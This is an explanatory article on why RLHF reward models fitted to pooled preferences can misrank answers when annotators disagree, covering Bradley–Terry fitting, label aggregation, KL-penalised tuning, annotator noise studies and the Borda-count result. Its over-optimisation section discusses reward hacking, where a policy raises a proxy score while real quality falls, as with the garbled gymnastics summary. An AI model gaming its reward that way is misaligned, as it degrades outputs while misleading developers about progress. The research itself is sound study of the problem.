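# Why maximising an averaged reward score can fail when annotators disagree

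## What does it mean to maximise an averaged reward score?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for tuning a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a single number. The developer then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its answers earn higher numbers. One number per answer is a reasonable summary when the annotators want the same thing, but they often want different things.

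*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses preference data that includes a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better, though neither side was necessarily mistaken. Suppose five people rate both answers out of ten, as follows.

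| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Short answer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5.4 |

Suppose three people mildly prefer a short answer and two strongly prefer a long one. The long answer has much higher average satisfaction, but the short one wins a majority vote. A reward model gives each answer a single score for all five people, so its ranking can match the average or the vote, but not both.

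### From comparisons to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. They sampled several summaries of each post and paid labellers to pick the better of two. They then fitted a reward model to the labellers' choices and optimised the policy against that model.

The fitting step uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that answer A beats answer B with probability

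$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. A gap of 0 means a coin flip. A gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap matters: as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting their scores until the human-written summaries averaged 0.

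The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. For each comparison, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer already scores far above the rejected one, and it grows roughly in line with the gap when the scores have the pair the wrong way round.

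### Where the annotators drop out

The loss uses a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer the annotator preferred, but not who the annotator was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Annotator identity is their main case, though the term also covers things like the day of the week.

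The standard model leaves out annotators' identities, which amounts to assuming that they all share one preference mechanism. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), states this assumption explicitly. Under it, a 60–40 split means that every annotator has the same weak preference and picks the more popular answer with probability 0.6. The split would then be label noise, meaning slips and inconsistency that average out if you ask the same person repeatedly. The necklace raters disagree systematically, since the same three will pick the short answer if you ask them again tomorrow. Bradley–Terry assigns a probability of 0.6 in both situations.

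Removing annotators' identities loses more than the reason for the split. It leaves only the fraction of people who prefer each answer in each pair, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) stresses that infinitely many different populations fit the same fractions. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 in a second population where half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, so no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish the two. Yet B is everyone's second choice in the first population, which makes it an obvious compromise, while in the second, half the people like B best and half like it least.

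Developers also have a choice about how to turn several votes on one pair into training data, and the choice changes the score.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the common practice is to keep the majority label. The necklace pair then enters the data as a win for the short answer, just like a pair on which all five annotators agreed. If this were the only comparison, the loss would keep shrinking however wide the gap became. Across many similar pairs, the distortion is smaller but still present. When a population splits 60–40, the majority of a random panel of five favours the more popular side 68% of the time, so the fitted gap is about 0.77.

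Alternatively, the developer can pool the individual labels, entering the pair five times, with three wins for the short answer and two for the long one. If $g$ is the short answer's score minus the long answer's, the total loss is $-3\log\sigma(g) - 2\log\sigma(-g)$. This is smallest when $\sigma(g) = 0.6$, so $g = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

With a fractional label, the pair appears once, labelled 0.6. The loss is then $-0.6\log\sigma(g) - 0.4\log\sigma(-g)$, which is one fifth of the pooled total and is minimised at the same $g$. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that any labelling scheme whose average label equals the true population fraction leads to the same expected loss, and that finer labels help only because real datasets are finite. Majority labels don't meet this condition, since their average is 0.68 when the true fraction is 0.6.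 *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats vote shares as estimates of the true preference probability and notes that a threshold turns a share back into a binary label, but a share can't be recovered from a single binary label.

So pooled and fractional labels preserve the size of a split, while majority labels exaggerate it. None of these schemes records that Persons 4 and 5 cared far more than the other three. Some developers do ask annotators how strongly they feel. Liu, Pan and colleagues report that Meta's Llama team collected four grades, from "significantly better" down to "marginally better", then merged the top two for Llama 3 and discarded the rest.

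### Raising the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer can retrain the policy by reinforcement learning. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy it started from, and the expectation runs over prompts and the policy's own answers. The second term is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The KL divergence is the average, over the tuned policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become since the start. It is zero for an unchanged policy. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep the output close to the sort of text on which the reward model was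 trained.

Liu and colleagues derive the best possible policy under this objective in their survey. It multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the necklace example, both answers start equally likely and the pooled gap is 0.41. At $\beta = 1$, the tuned policy gives the short answer 60% of the time, matching the annotators. At $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the short answer 98% of the time. With the same five annotators and the same three-to-two vote, weakening the penalty is enough to make the policy almost always give the same answer, which Halpern and colleagues describe as preference collapse.

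Best-of-n sampling gets a similar result without retraining. The policy produces n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. If the two necklace answers are equally likely, the best of four is the short one 94% of the time. The size of the gap between their scores doesn't matter, because best-of-n uses only the order. When no two samples tie, the method's KL divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so the measure is good for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method but poor for comparing the two methods.

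Post-training has grown more elaborate since 2020. According to the textbook, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of it, and much of the reinforcement learning uses rewards based on things a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Those rewards don't capture tone, helpfulness or style, so developers still depend on learned preferences for these qualities. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons. It starts from the same objective and the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so it still pools annotators' preferences, though less visibly.

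### Over-optimisation

The reward model produces a proxy score, which stands in for something the developer cares about more. For a general-purpose assistant, that is plausibly the population mean, the average satisfaction an answer would give across everyone whose preferences are meant to count. Over-optimisation means raising the proxy score past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. Gao and colleagues connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-optimisation is the part of reward hacking that researchers can most easily measure. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the broader term to any behaviour that earns score by means the developer would reject.

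In an early example of over-optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the labellers' actual preference fell, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human judgement. One heavily optimised summary, of a post by a 28-year-old Reddit user who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

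It would be easy to read this as a story about annotators who disagreed, but the study gives little support for that. The team trained its labellers to agree with the researchers and monitored how well they did. Its explanation for the decline was that the reward model had limited capacity and had seen a modest number of comparisons, drawn from a narrow range of summaries. The same decline also appeared when the team optimised ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. ROUGE has no annotators in it at all. Whatever disagreement adds to over-optimisation, over-optimisation doesn't need it. (Later work measured the curves much more carefully, using a second reward model in place of people.)

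A flawed score also does not always make quality rise and then fall. In the simplest counterexample, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the proxy equals the true quality plus a constant. Choosing by the proxy then does no harm, because it still ranks every answer correctly. Quality can also fall from the first step, as in the necklace example. Average satisfaction there is 6.3 at the start, when the two answers are equally likely, and drops to 6.1 at $\beta = 1$ and 5.4 at $\beta = 0.1$, while the expected proxy score climbs throughout. The outcome depends on whether the score's errors are concentrated in the answers that optimisation favours.

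### Three different failures

Disagreement among annotators can turn up in three separate problems, and they call for different remedies.

The *wrong target* is a fitted score that ranks answers differently from the population mean even with unlimited data. In a hypothetical from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-advice chatbot come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants (US aid for low-income students). The fitted score therefore ranks information about the grants near the bottom, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. The necklace scores have the same fault, because the short answer would still score 0.41 higher after a million votes if they split 60–40.

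A *noisy target* is a score that contains errors because data and annotators are limited, and optimisation then selects for those errors. For example, a reward model trained on only a handful of one-line answers may overrate a few of them by chance, and a search through a thousand candidates is likely to put one of those few on top. More labels help with the part of the error that comes from having too few.

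The third failure, *unequal outcome*, can occur even when the score is perfectly accurate. Suppose one answer earns ratings of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 1, and another earns 8 from everybody. The first has the higher population mean, 8.2 to 8, so maximising the mean selects it and leaves one person in five with an answer they can hardly use.

Only the wrong target and the noisy target are over-optimisation in the strict sense, because in both the proxy rises while the population mean stalls or falls. With an unequal outcome, the proxy is the population mean, so they cannot diverge, and any complaint has to be about the goal. If you redefined quality as the satisfaction of the worst-served person, the score and the quality would diverge, but you would need an ethical argument to justify that new definition, since a measurement can't justify it.

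The literature often blurs these distinctions. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way of choosing among sampled answers, says in its abstract that systematic disagreement "makes mean-reward maximization brittle and susceptible to proxy over-optimization". "Brittle" could mean that reducing varied preferences to one number gives the wrong ranking, that contested answers are hard to score accurately, or that a good average can hide some very unhappy users. The paper's introduction is more careful, and treats over-optimisation as a further problem that makes the brittleness worse. The easiest link to defend between disagreement and over-optimisation is a statistical one, which *DARC* also describes. When a developer estimates an answer's mean from n direct ratings, the main part of the error is proportional to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the ratings.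 An answer whose ratings are spread twice as widely therefore needs about four times as many ratings for its average to be equally reliable.

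## How much do annotators disagree, and how much of it is noise?

A wide spread of ratings can come from label noise or systematic disagreement, so a developer needs to know how often annotators disagree and how much of that disagreement would persist if the same people judged again. Several datasets include figures for how often annotators disagree, but very few studies have measured how much of the disagreement persists.

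### How often annotators split

The most detailed figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who obtained the individual votes behind two datasets whose makers had released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers, marking one answer as slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues converted the scores into preferences, treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

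A pair counts as "diverging" if the annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By that rule, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. HelpSteer2's scoring method may partly explain these differences, since an annotator who gives both answers a 4 counts as undecided even if they would have picked one when asked to choose.

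The treatment of ties can change the measured rate of disagreement a great deal. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas generated by language models. Two annotators gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. The share of pairs with any disagreement also depends on the number of annotators. If each annotator independently picks the more popular answer 80% of the time, three annotators will split on 48% of pairs and five will split on 67%.

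Cohen's kappa avoids the problem of panel size by looking at two annotators at a time, and it also corrects for lucky agreement. In its basic form,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Zhang and colleagues use a weighted version, in which a disagreement counts in proportion to the square of its size. Going from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better" is four steps on the scale, so it counts sixteen times as much as a one-step difference. Kappa is then 1 minus the average squared gap between annotators, divided by the gap that chance would produce. MultiPref's kappa is 0.268, which means that the squared gap is 73% of its chance level. For HelpSteer2, kappa is 0.389 and the gap is 61% of its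 chance level.

### Why published agreement is often higher

Dataset makers usually publish much higher agreement figures, and filtering explains much of the difference. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced the dataset of the same name, reports a kappa of 0.465 for the initial helpfulness scores and 0.706 for the final ones. Between those two measurements, the team kept only the three annotations of each sample that agreed best, and the team and its vendor discarded about half of all annotations.

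In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for a successor dataset with 40,476 samples. Three to five annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is). The team again kept the three closest votes, then dropped the pair if those three were more than two steps apart. If five annotators vote −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the three closest votes are 1, 2 and 2, so the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the second answer, although two of the five clearly preferred the first. A kappa computed after this step describes the cleaned labels and can't be used to estimate how much people agree.

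Other recent datasets are hard to compare with the 39% and 24% figures. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that votes are split on a substantial fraction of comparisons in MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, but some of the votes across these four datasets come from language models acting as judges. Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, is more promising because it has 2,582 prompts with at least ten human annotators each.

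*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives a reason to think that ordinary datasets understate disagreement. It reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, who chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three of the four answers were chosen to cover opposite poles of a value, such as religious and secular outlooks, and a balance between them. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, the values in their answers matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Annotators can only express disagreement about differences between the answers they are shown, so if both answers to a question about grief are secular, their choices can't show who wanted a religious one.

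### Most prompts divide people only a little

Zou and colleagues measured how unevenly disagreement is spread. They sampled five answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench, two standard sets of test prompts, and had five people rate every answer from 0 to 10. For each prompt, they recorded the highest rating variance among the five answers.

| | Mean variance | 80th percentile | 90th percentile |
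|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| MT-Bench | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.32 |

Ratings of 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 have a variance of 0.7, close to both mean variances. Ratings of 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9 have a variance of 1.7, which only about one in ten AlpacaEval prompts reaches. The means and the one-in-ten figure describe the most contested of five answers, so annotators disagree even less about the typical answer. The invented ratings in the necklace example have variances of 2.7 and 4.8, so they show far more disagreement than most prompts produce.

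Some of the unevenness must be due to chance, because five ratings give only a rough estimate of a variance. But if all answers had the same underlying spread and the ratings were roughly normal, the 90th percentile would be about 1.5 times the mean. It is 2.2 times on AlpacaEval and 2.0 times on MT-Bench, so some prompts seem more divisive than others, or at least harder to rate consistently.

### What the disagreements are about

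To find out why annotators disagree, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
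| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160%. In one underspecified prompt, the user asked the model to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One answer was a first-person introduction from a robust and scalable server, while the other was a command prompt ready for input. Both are fair readings of the request. The two datasets probably differ on refusals because MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

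These percentages are rough. Three of the authors tested the scheme by separately coding 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was what is usually called moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Each figure in the table is based on at most 150 pairs per dataset, so from sampling error alone, the true figure for verbosity could easily be 30% or 46% rather than 38%.

Annotators give style less weight in their explanations. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort the reasons annotators wrote for their choices, and only 5.9% of them mentioned stylistic factors. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because HelpSteer2 treats verbosity and complexity as separate quality attributes, which the 5.9% excludes, and because the explanations also cover pairs on which annotators agreed. The guidelines also told annotators to concentrate on substance, so anyone swayed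 by a tidy layout had a reason not to write that down.

### Does a reason to disagree rule out noise?

Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections" rather than annotators' errors. Their coding of the disagreements shows that reasonable people could differ on most of these pairs, which is a good argument against treating every dissenting vote as a mistake, but it doesn't establish that the annotators' differences were stable.

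The scheme has no category for annotators' mistakes. The "errors" in the table are errors in the answers, such as a made-up fact that one annotator noticed and another missed. If an annotator misread a prompt or clicked the wrong button, the coders would still have had to pick one of the ten causes, and they could usually have picked a difference in length or layout.

The coding also covered only diverging pairs. Two answers from different models tend to differ in length and layout whether or not annotators agree about them. Linking verbosity to disagreement would require also coding pairs that annotators agreed on and showing that differences in length are less common there.

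Nor does a high split rate rule out noise. If everyone agreed about which answer was better but each annotator picked the wrong one 12% of the time, four annotators would split on 40% of pairs. That is about MultiPref's rate, with no difference in taste at all. (The calculation ignores ties and the rule about significant preferences.)

### Asking the same person twice

The direct way to separate systematic disagreement from label noise is to show people the same pair again after they have had time to forget it. Suppose person $i$ picks answer A with probability $q_i$ each time. Let $S$ be how often people agree with themselves on average, and let $B$ be how often two different people agree. Then

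$$S - B = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_i)$$

where the variance is taken across people. In the necklace example, everyone agrees with themselves, so $S$ is 100%, while $B$ is 52% in a large population with the same 60–40 split. If everyone instead picked the short answer with probability 0.6, $S$ and $B$ would both be 52%. The share of disagreement that is systematic is $(S-B)/(1-B)$, which comes to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The same formula works when there are more than two labels.

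Researchers seldom check whether annotators give the same label when they see an item again. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that measured annotators' agreement with themselves. In their own test, sixteen people labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and labelled them again two weeks later. Average self-agreement was 74.2%, compared with 66.7% agreement between people.

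By the formula above, about 23% of the disagreement was systematic, ranging from 15% for sentiment to 34% for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The rest was no greater than people's disagreement with their own earlier answers. This estimate counts a genuine change of mind as noise, and it would be too high if people remembered their first answers. It also comes from a small group and from items the team chose because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. None of the tasks involved choosing between a chatbot's answers, so the 23% shouldn't be applied to MultiPref.

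Abercrombie and colleagues hoped the two kinds of agreement would separate subjective items, on which people differ but are each consistent, from ambiguous ones, on which even individuals are inconsistent. Two researchers read the items and labelled them subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task, and their labels had no significant relation to either kind of measured agreement. If trained readers can't recognise a stable difference of opinion by reading an item, that is a reason not to infer one from reading a MultiPref pair.

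A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to the data used in RLHF. Participants compared two answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for answers they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly better." Since even strong preferences changed about a quarter of the time, strong votes on both sides of a pair don't prove that people have a lasting disagreement.

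If each of those people had a fixed preference and departed from it at random, a repeat rate of 68% would mean they departed from it 20% of the time. At that rate, four annotators with the same preference would split on 59% of pairs, well above MultiPref's 39%. I wouldn't rely on the exact figure, because it comes from only ten people and a switch to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat.

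Noise on this scale is still large enough that it could explain much of the disagreement in preference data. The test can't show how much annotators disagree with one another, because each participant judged answers to their own queries and no two people judged the same pair.

MultiPref allows an easier check because it identifies individual annotators, whereas HelpSteer2 does not (*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, 2026). Researchers can look at whether someone who chooses the shorter answer on one prompt tends to do so on others. A consistent preference like this would be evidence of taste, even without repeated pairs.

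*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) identifies cases in existing datasets where an annotator happened to rate the same or equivalent content more than once. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the paper compares each annotator's ratings of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. In one comparison in six, the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

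In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Errors that lean one way don't cancel out when a developer adds more annotators of the same kind, so they can shift the target. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetic, however, because someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent.

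Repeat tests also can't separate differences in preference from different readings of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who reads "helpful" as informative and another who reads it as emotionally supportive. Each would give the same answer next week, so the formula would count their disagreement as systematic. Yet they might agree completely if the instructions specified which kind of help to judge, and in that case the developer should rewrite the question before trying to model two groups of users.

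## What does a single score measure when the people behind it disagree?

Suppose the developer has clarified the instructions, every annotator is perfectly consistent, and comparisons are unlimited. All the remaining disagreement is then systematic, so the target is no longer noisy, but the reward model must still turn conflicting preferences into one number per answer. Its ranking of answers in this ideal case can be described exactly, and it can differ from a ranking by average satisfaction.

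### The score counts wins

An answer's average win rate is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative answer to the same prompt. Ranking answers by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to pooled comparisons put the answers in the same order.

The theorem assumes that the developer picks pairs of answers uniformly at random, collects unlimited comparisons and lets each answer's score take any value. Real reward models don't meet the last condition, because one network has to score answers to a huge range of prompts. The theorem therefore gives the ranking that training would reach with enough data and a flexible enough network.

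The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For answer $a$, that condition is

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the fraction of people who prefer $a$ to $c$. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $a$ when it meets each rival once, and the right side is the actual number. The fit can get individual pairs wrong, but it must get every answer's total right. Now give each answer half a win for a tie with itself, so that all of them face the same opponents. The predicted total then depends only on the answer's own score, and it rises as the score rises. A higher score therefore always goes with more wins.

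Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Early versions assumed that the Bradley–Terry model correctly described the comparisons. The ranking result doesn't need that assumption, so it applies to people who disagree.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers. The columns below show how satisfied each group is with each answer.

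| | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Mean | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. If C's score is 0, the fitted scores are about 1.03 for A and 1.17 for B. These scores imply that B beats A 54% of the time, but B actually loses to A 60% of the time. In the necklace example, the fitted scores gave the same ranking as the majority but not the mean. Here their ranking matches neither, because B's big win over C outweighs its loss to A.

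C is nobody's favourite among the first 90% of people, yet the order of A and B depends on it. Halpern and colleagues extend the theorem to unequal sampling, where wins against frequently sampled answers count for more. Under their formula, B ranks above A only if C makes up more than a quarter of the sampled answers. They point out that language models often produce many near-copies of one answer that differ slightly in wording or length. A developer who happened to sample a few more paraphrases of C could therefore reverse the order of A and B without anyone changing their mind.

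According to Halpern and colleagues, if the developer replaces each split with the population's majority verdict, the fit instead follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. That puts A first in this example, as the mean does. With only two answers, however, both rules reduce to a majority vote, so neither helps when a minority cares much more than the majority.

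The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Suppose people in the largest group realise B is the main rival to their favourite, A. If slightly more than a sixth of them claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops below 60% and A takes first place.

### Strong feelings shrink

A second result from Siththaranjan and colleagues makes the difference between the Borda count and the population mean easier to see:

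$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

Here $z$ is a randomly chosen person and $u(a,z)$ is that person's satisfaction with answer $a$. $F_z$ turns satisfaction into a rank, which is the fraction of answers the person likes less than $a$, with ties counting as half. The population mean is the same expression without $F_z$. So the mean averages how satisfied people are with the answer, whereas the Borda count averages how highly they rank it.

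In the three-answer example, each person's favourite gets a rank of 5/6, their second choice 1/2 and their last choice 1/6. For the largest group, replacing C with B adds one point of satisfaction and replacing B with A adds seven, but each change adds 1/3 to the rank.

The effect is gentler when there are many answers. If a person's satisfaction follows a bell curve, an improvement from average to one standard deviation above average raises an answer's rank by 34 percentage points, but an improvement from two standard deviations above to three raises it by only 2. The Borda count therefore gives much more weight to differences near the middle than to differences between extreme answers. $F_z$ would be a straight line only if everyone's satisfaction were spread evenly over the same range, in which case the Borda count would order answers just as the mean does.

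Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation where the answers were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everybody's satisfaction equalled the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, half the people got twice the number and the other half got nothing. Average satisfaction therefore always equals the number, and the best answer is 1. The Borda count, however, rises to 0.9 for answers just below 0.8, then drops to 0.45 at 0.8. The contested answer at 1 has a Borda count of 0.55, the same as the uncontested answer at 0.45, even though the answer at 0.45 gives less than half the average satisfaction. The team fitted scores to simulated comparisons, and these closely followed the Borda count. A policy that maximised them would produce answers just below 0.8.

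This compression has an advantage, because a rule based on ranks stops anyone from dominating the result by caring, or claiming to care, a thousand times more than everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But the rule also treats a desperate need and an exaggerated complaint in the same way.

### The college-aid example, with numbers

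The hypothetical college-advice chatbot shows how harmful this can be. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't put numbers on the benefits, so suppose that 20% of students gain 10 points from seeing information about Pell Grants, and the other 80% lose 1 point because it replaces something they would rather read. Showing the information raises average satisfaction by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But students prefer it in only 20% of comparisons, so its fitted score is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to leaving it out.

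Suppose the chatbot initially includes the information half the time, and the developer tunes it against this score with a progressively weaker KL penalty.

| | Answers with grant information | Average proxy score | Average benefit per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50% | −0.69 | 0.60 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 20% | −0.28 | 0.24 |
| Penalty weight 0.5 | 6% | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | about one in a million | 0.00 | 0.00 |

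As in the necklace example, quality falls from the first step while the proxy score rises, so stopping early can only limit the damage.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no subgroup of annotators strongly objects to. This fairly describes how the rule treats ranks, since an answer that many people put last does badly. But it can mislead if "strongly" refers to how much people lose. The students who need the grants object very strongly to the winning answer here, but each of their votes counts the same as a mild preference.

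The score can be right in such cases. If the grant information were worth only 2 points to the students who need it, including it would lower average satisfaction by 0.4, and ranking it lower would be correct. The break-even value is 4 points. The vote splits 20–80 whether the information is worth 2 points or 200, so the developer can't tell from the comparisons whether including it raises or lowers average satisfaction.

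### When the score gets the order right

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that disagreement is harmless under certain conditions. Write each person's satisfaction with an answer as the population mean plus a personal deviation. If the deviations for different answers are independent and have the same distribution, the fitted scores rank the answers by their means. (The theorem also needs a technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy.)

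This is because every answer then has the same pattern of opinion around its mean. If one answer has a higher mean than another, its whole pattern is shifted upwards, so it beats any third answer at least as often as the other does, and it wins more than half of the direct comparisons between the two.

In the college-aid example, the deviations have very different distributions. A few students value the grant information well above the mean and most value it slightly below, while everyone feels the same about leaving it out. Independence can easily fail too. Someone who dislikes long answers will probably rate all the long answers to a prompt below the average, so the deviations for those answers are correlated. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward model can still rank answers correctly when they fail.

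Unequal spread alone can change the ranking, even when opinions are symmetric. Suppose satisfaction with each of three answers follows an independent normal distribution:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 3 | 59% |
| B | 1.0 | 1 | 62% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 30% |

A has the higher mean and narrowly beats B head to head. But A beats C only 65% of the time, while B beats C 76% of the time, so B gets the higher score. Wide disagreement pulls an answer's win rates towards 50%. This lowers the score of a good answer, which fits Halpern and colleagues' observation that the Borda count marks down polarising answers, but it raises the score of a bad one. For example, an answer with a mean of −1 would beat C 24% of the time if its standard deviation were 1, and 38% if it were 3.

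### What comparisons cannot reveal

Switching to a better voting rule can't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of the population means from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data on every pair.

The proof uses two populations and two answers. In both populations, everyone's satisfaction with answer A is 0. In the first, answer B gives half the people 3 and the other half −1, for a mean of 1. In the second, B gives half the people 1 and the other half −3, for a mean of −1. Comparisons between A and B split 50–50 in both populations, so any method that uses only comparisons must give the same result for both. Its ranking of A and B by mean satisfaction is therefore wrong for at least one of them.

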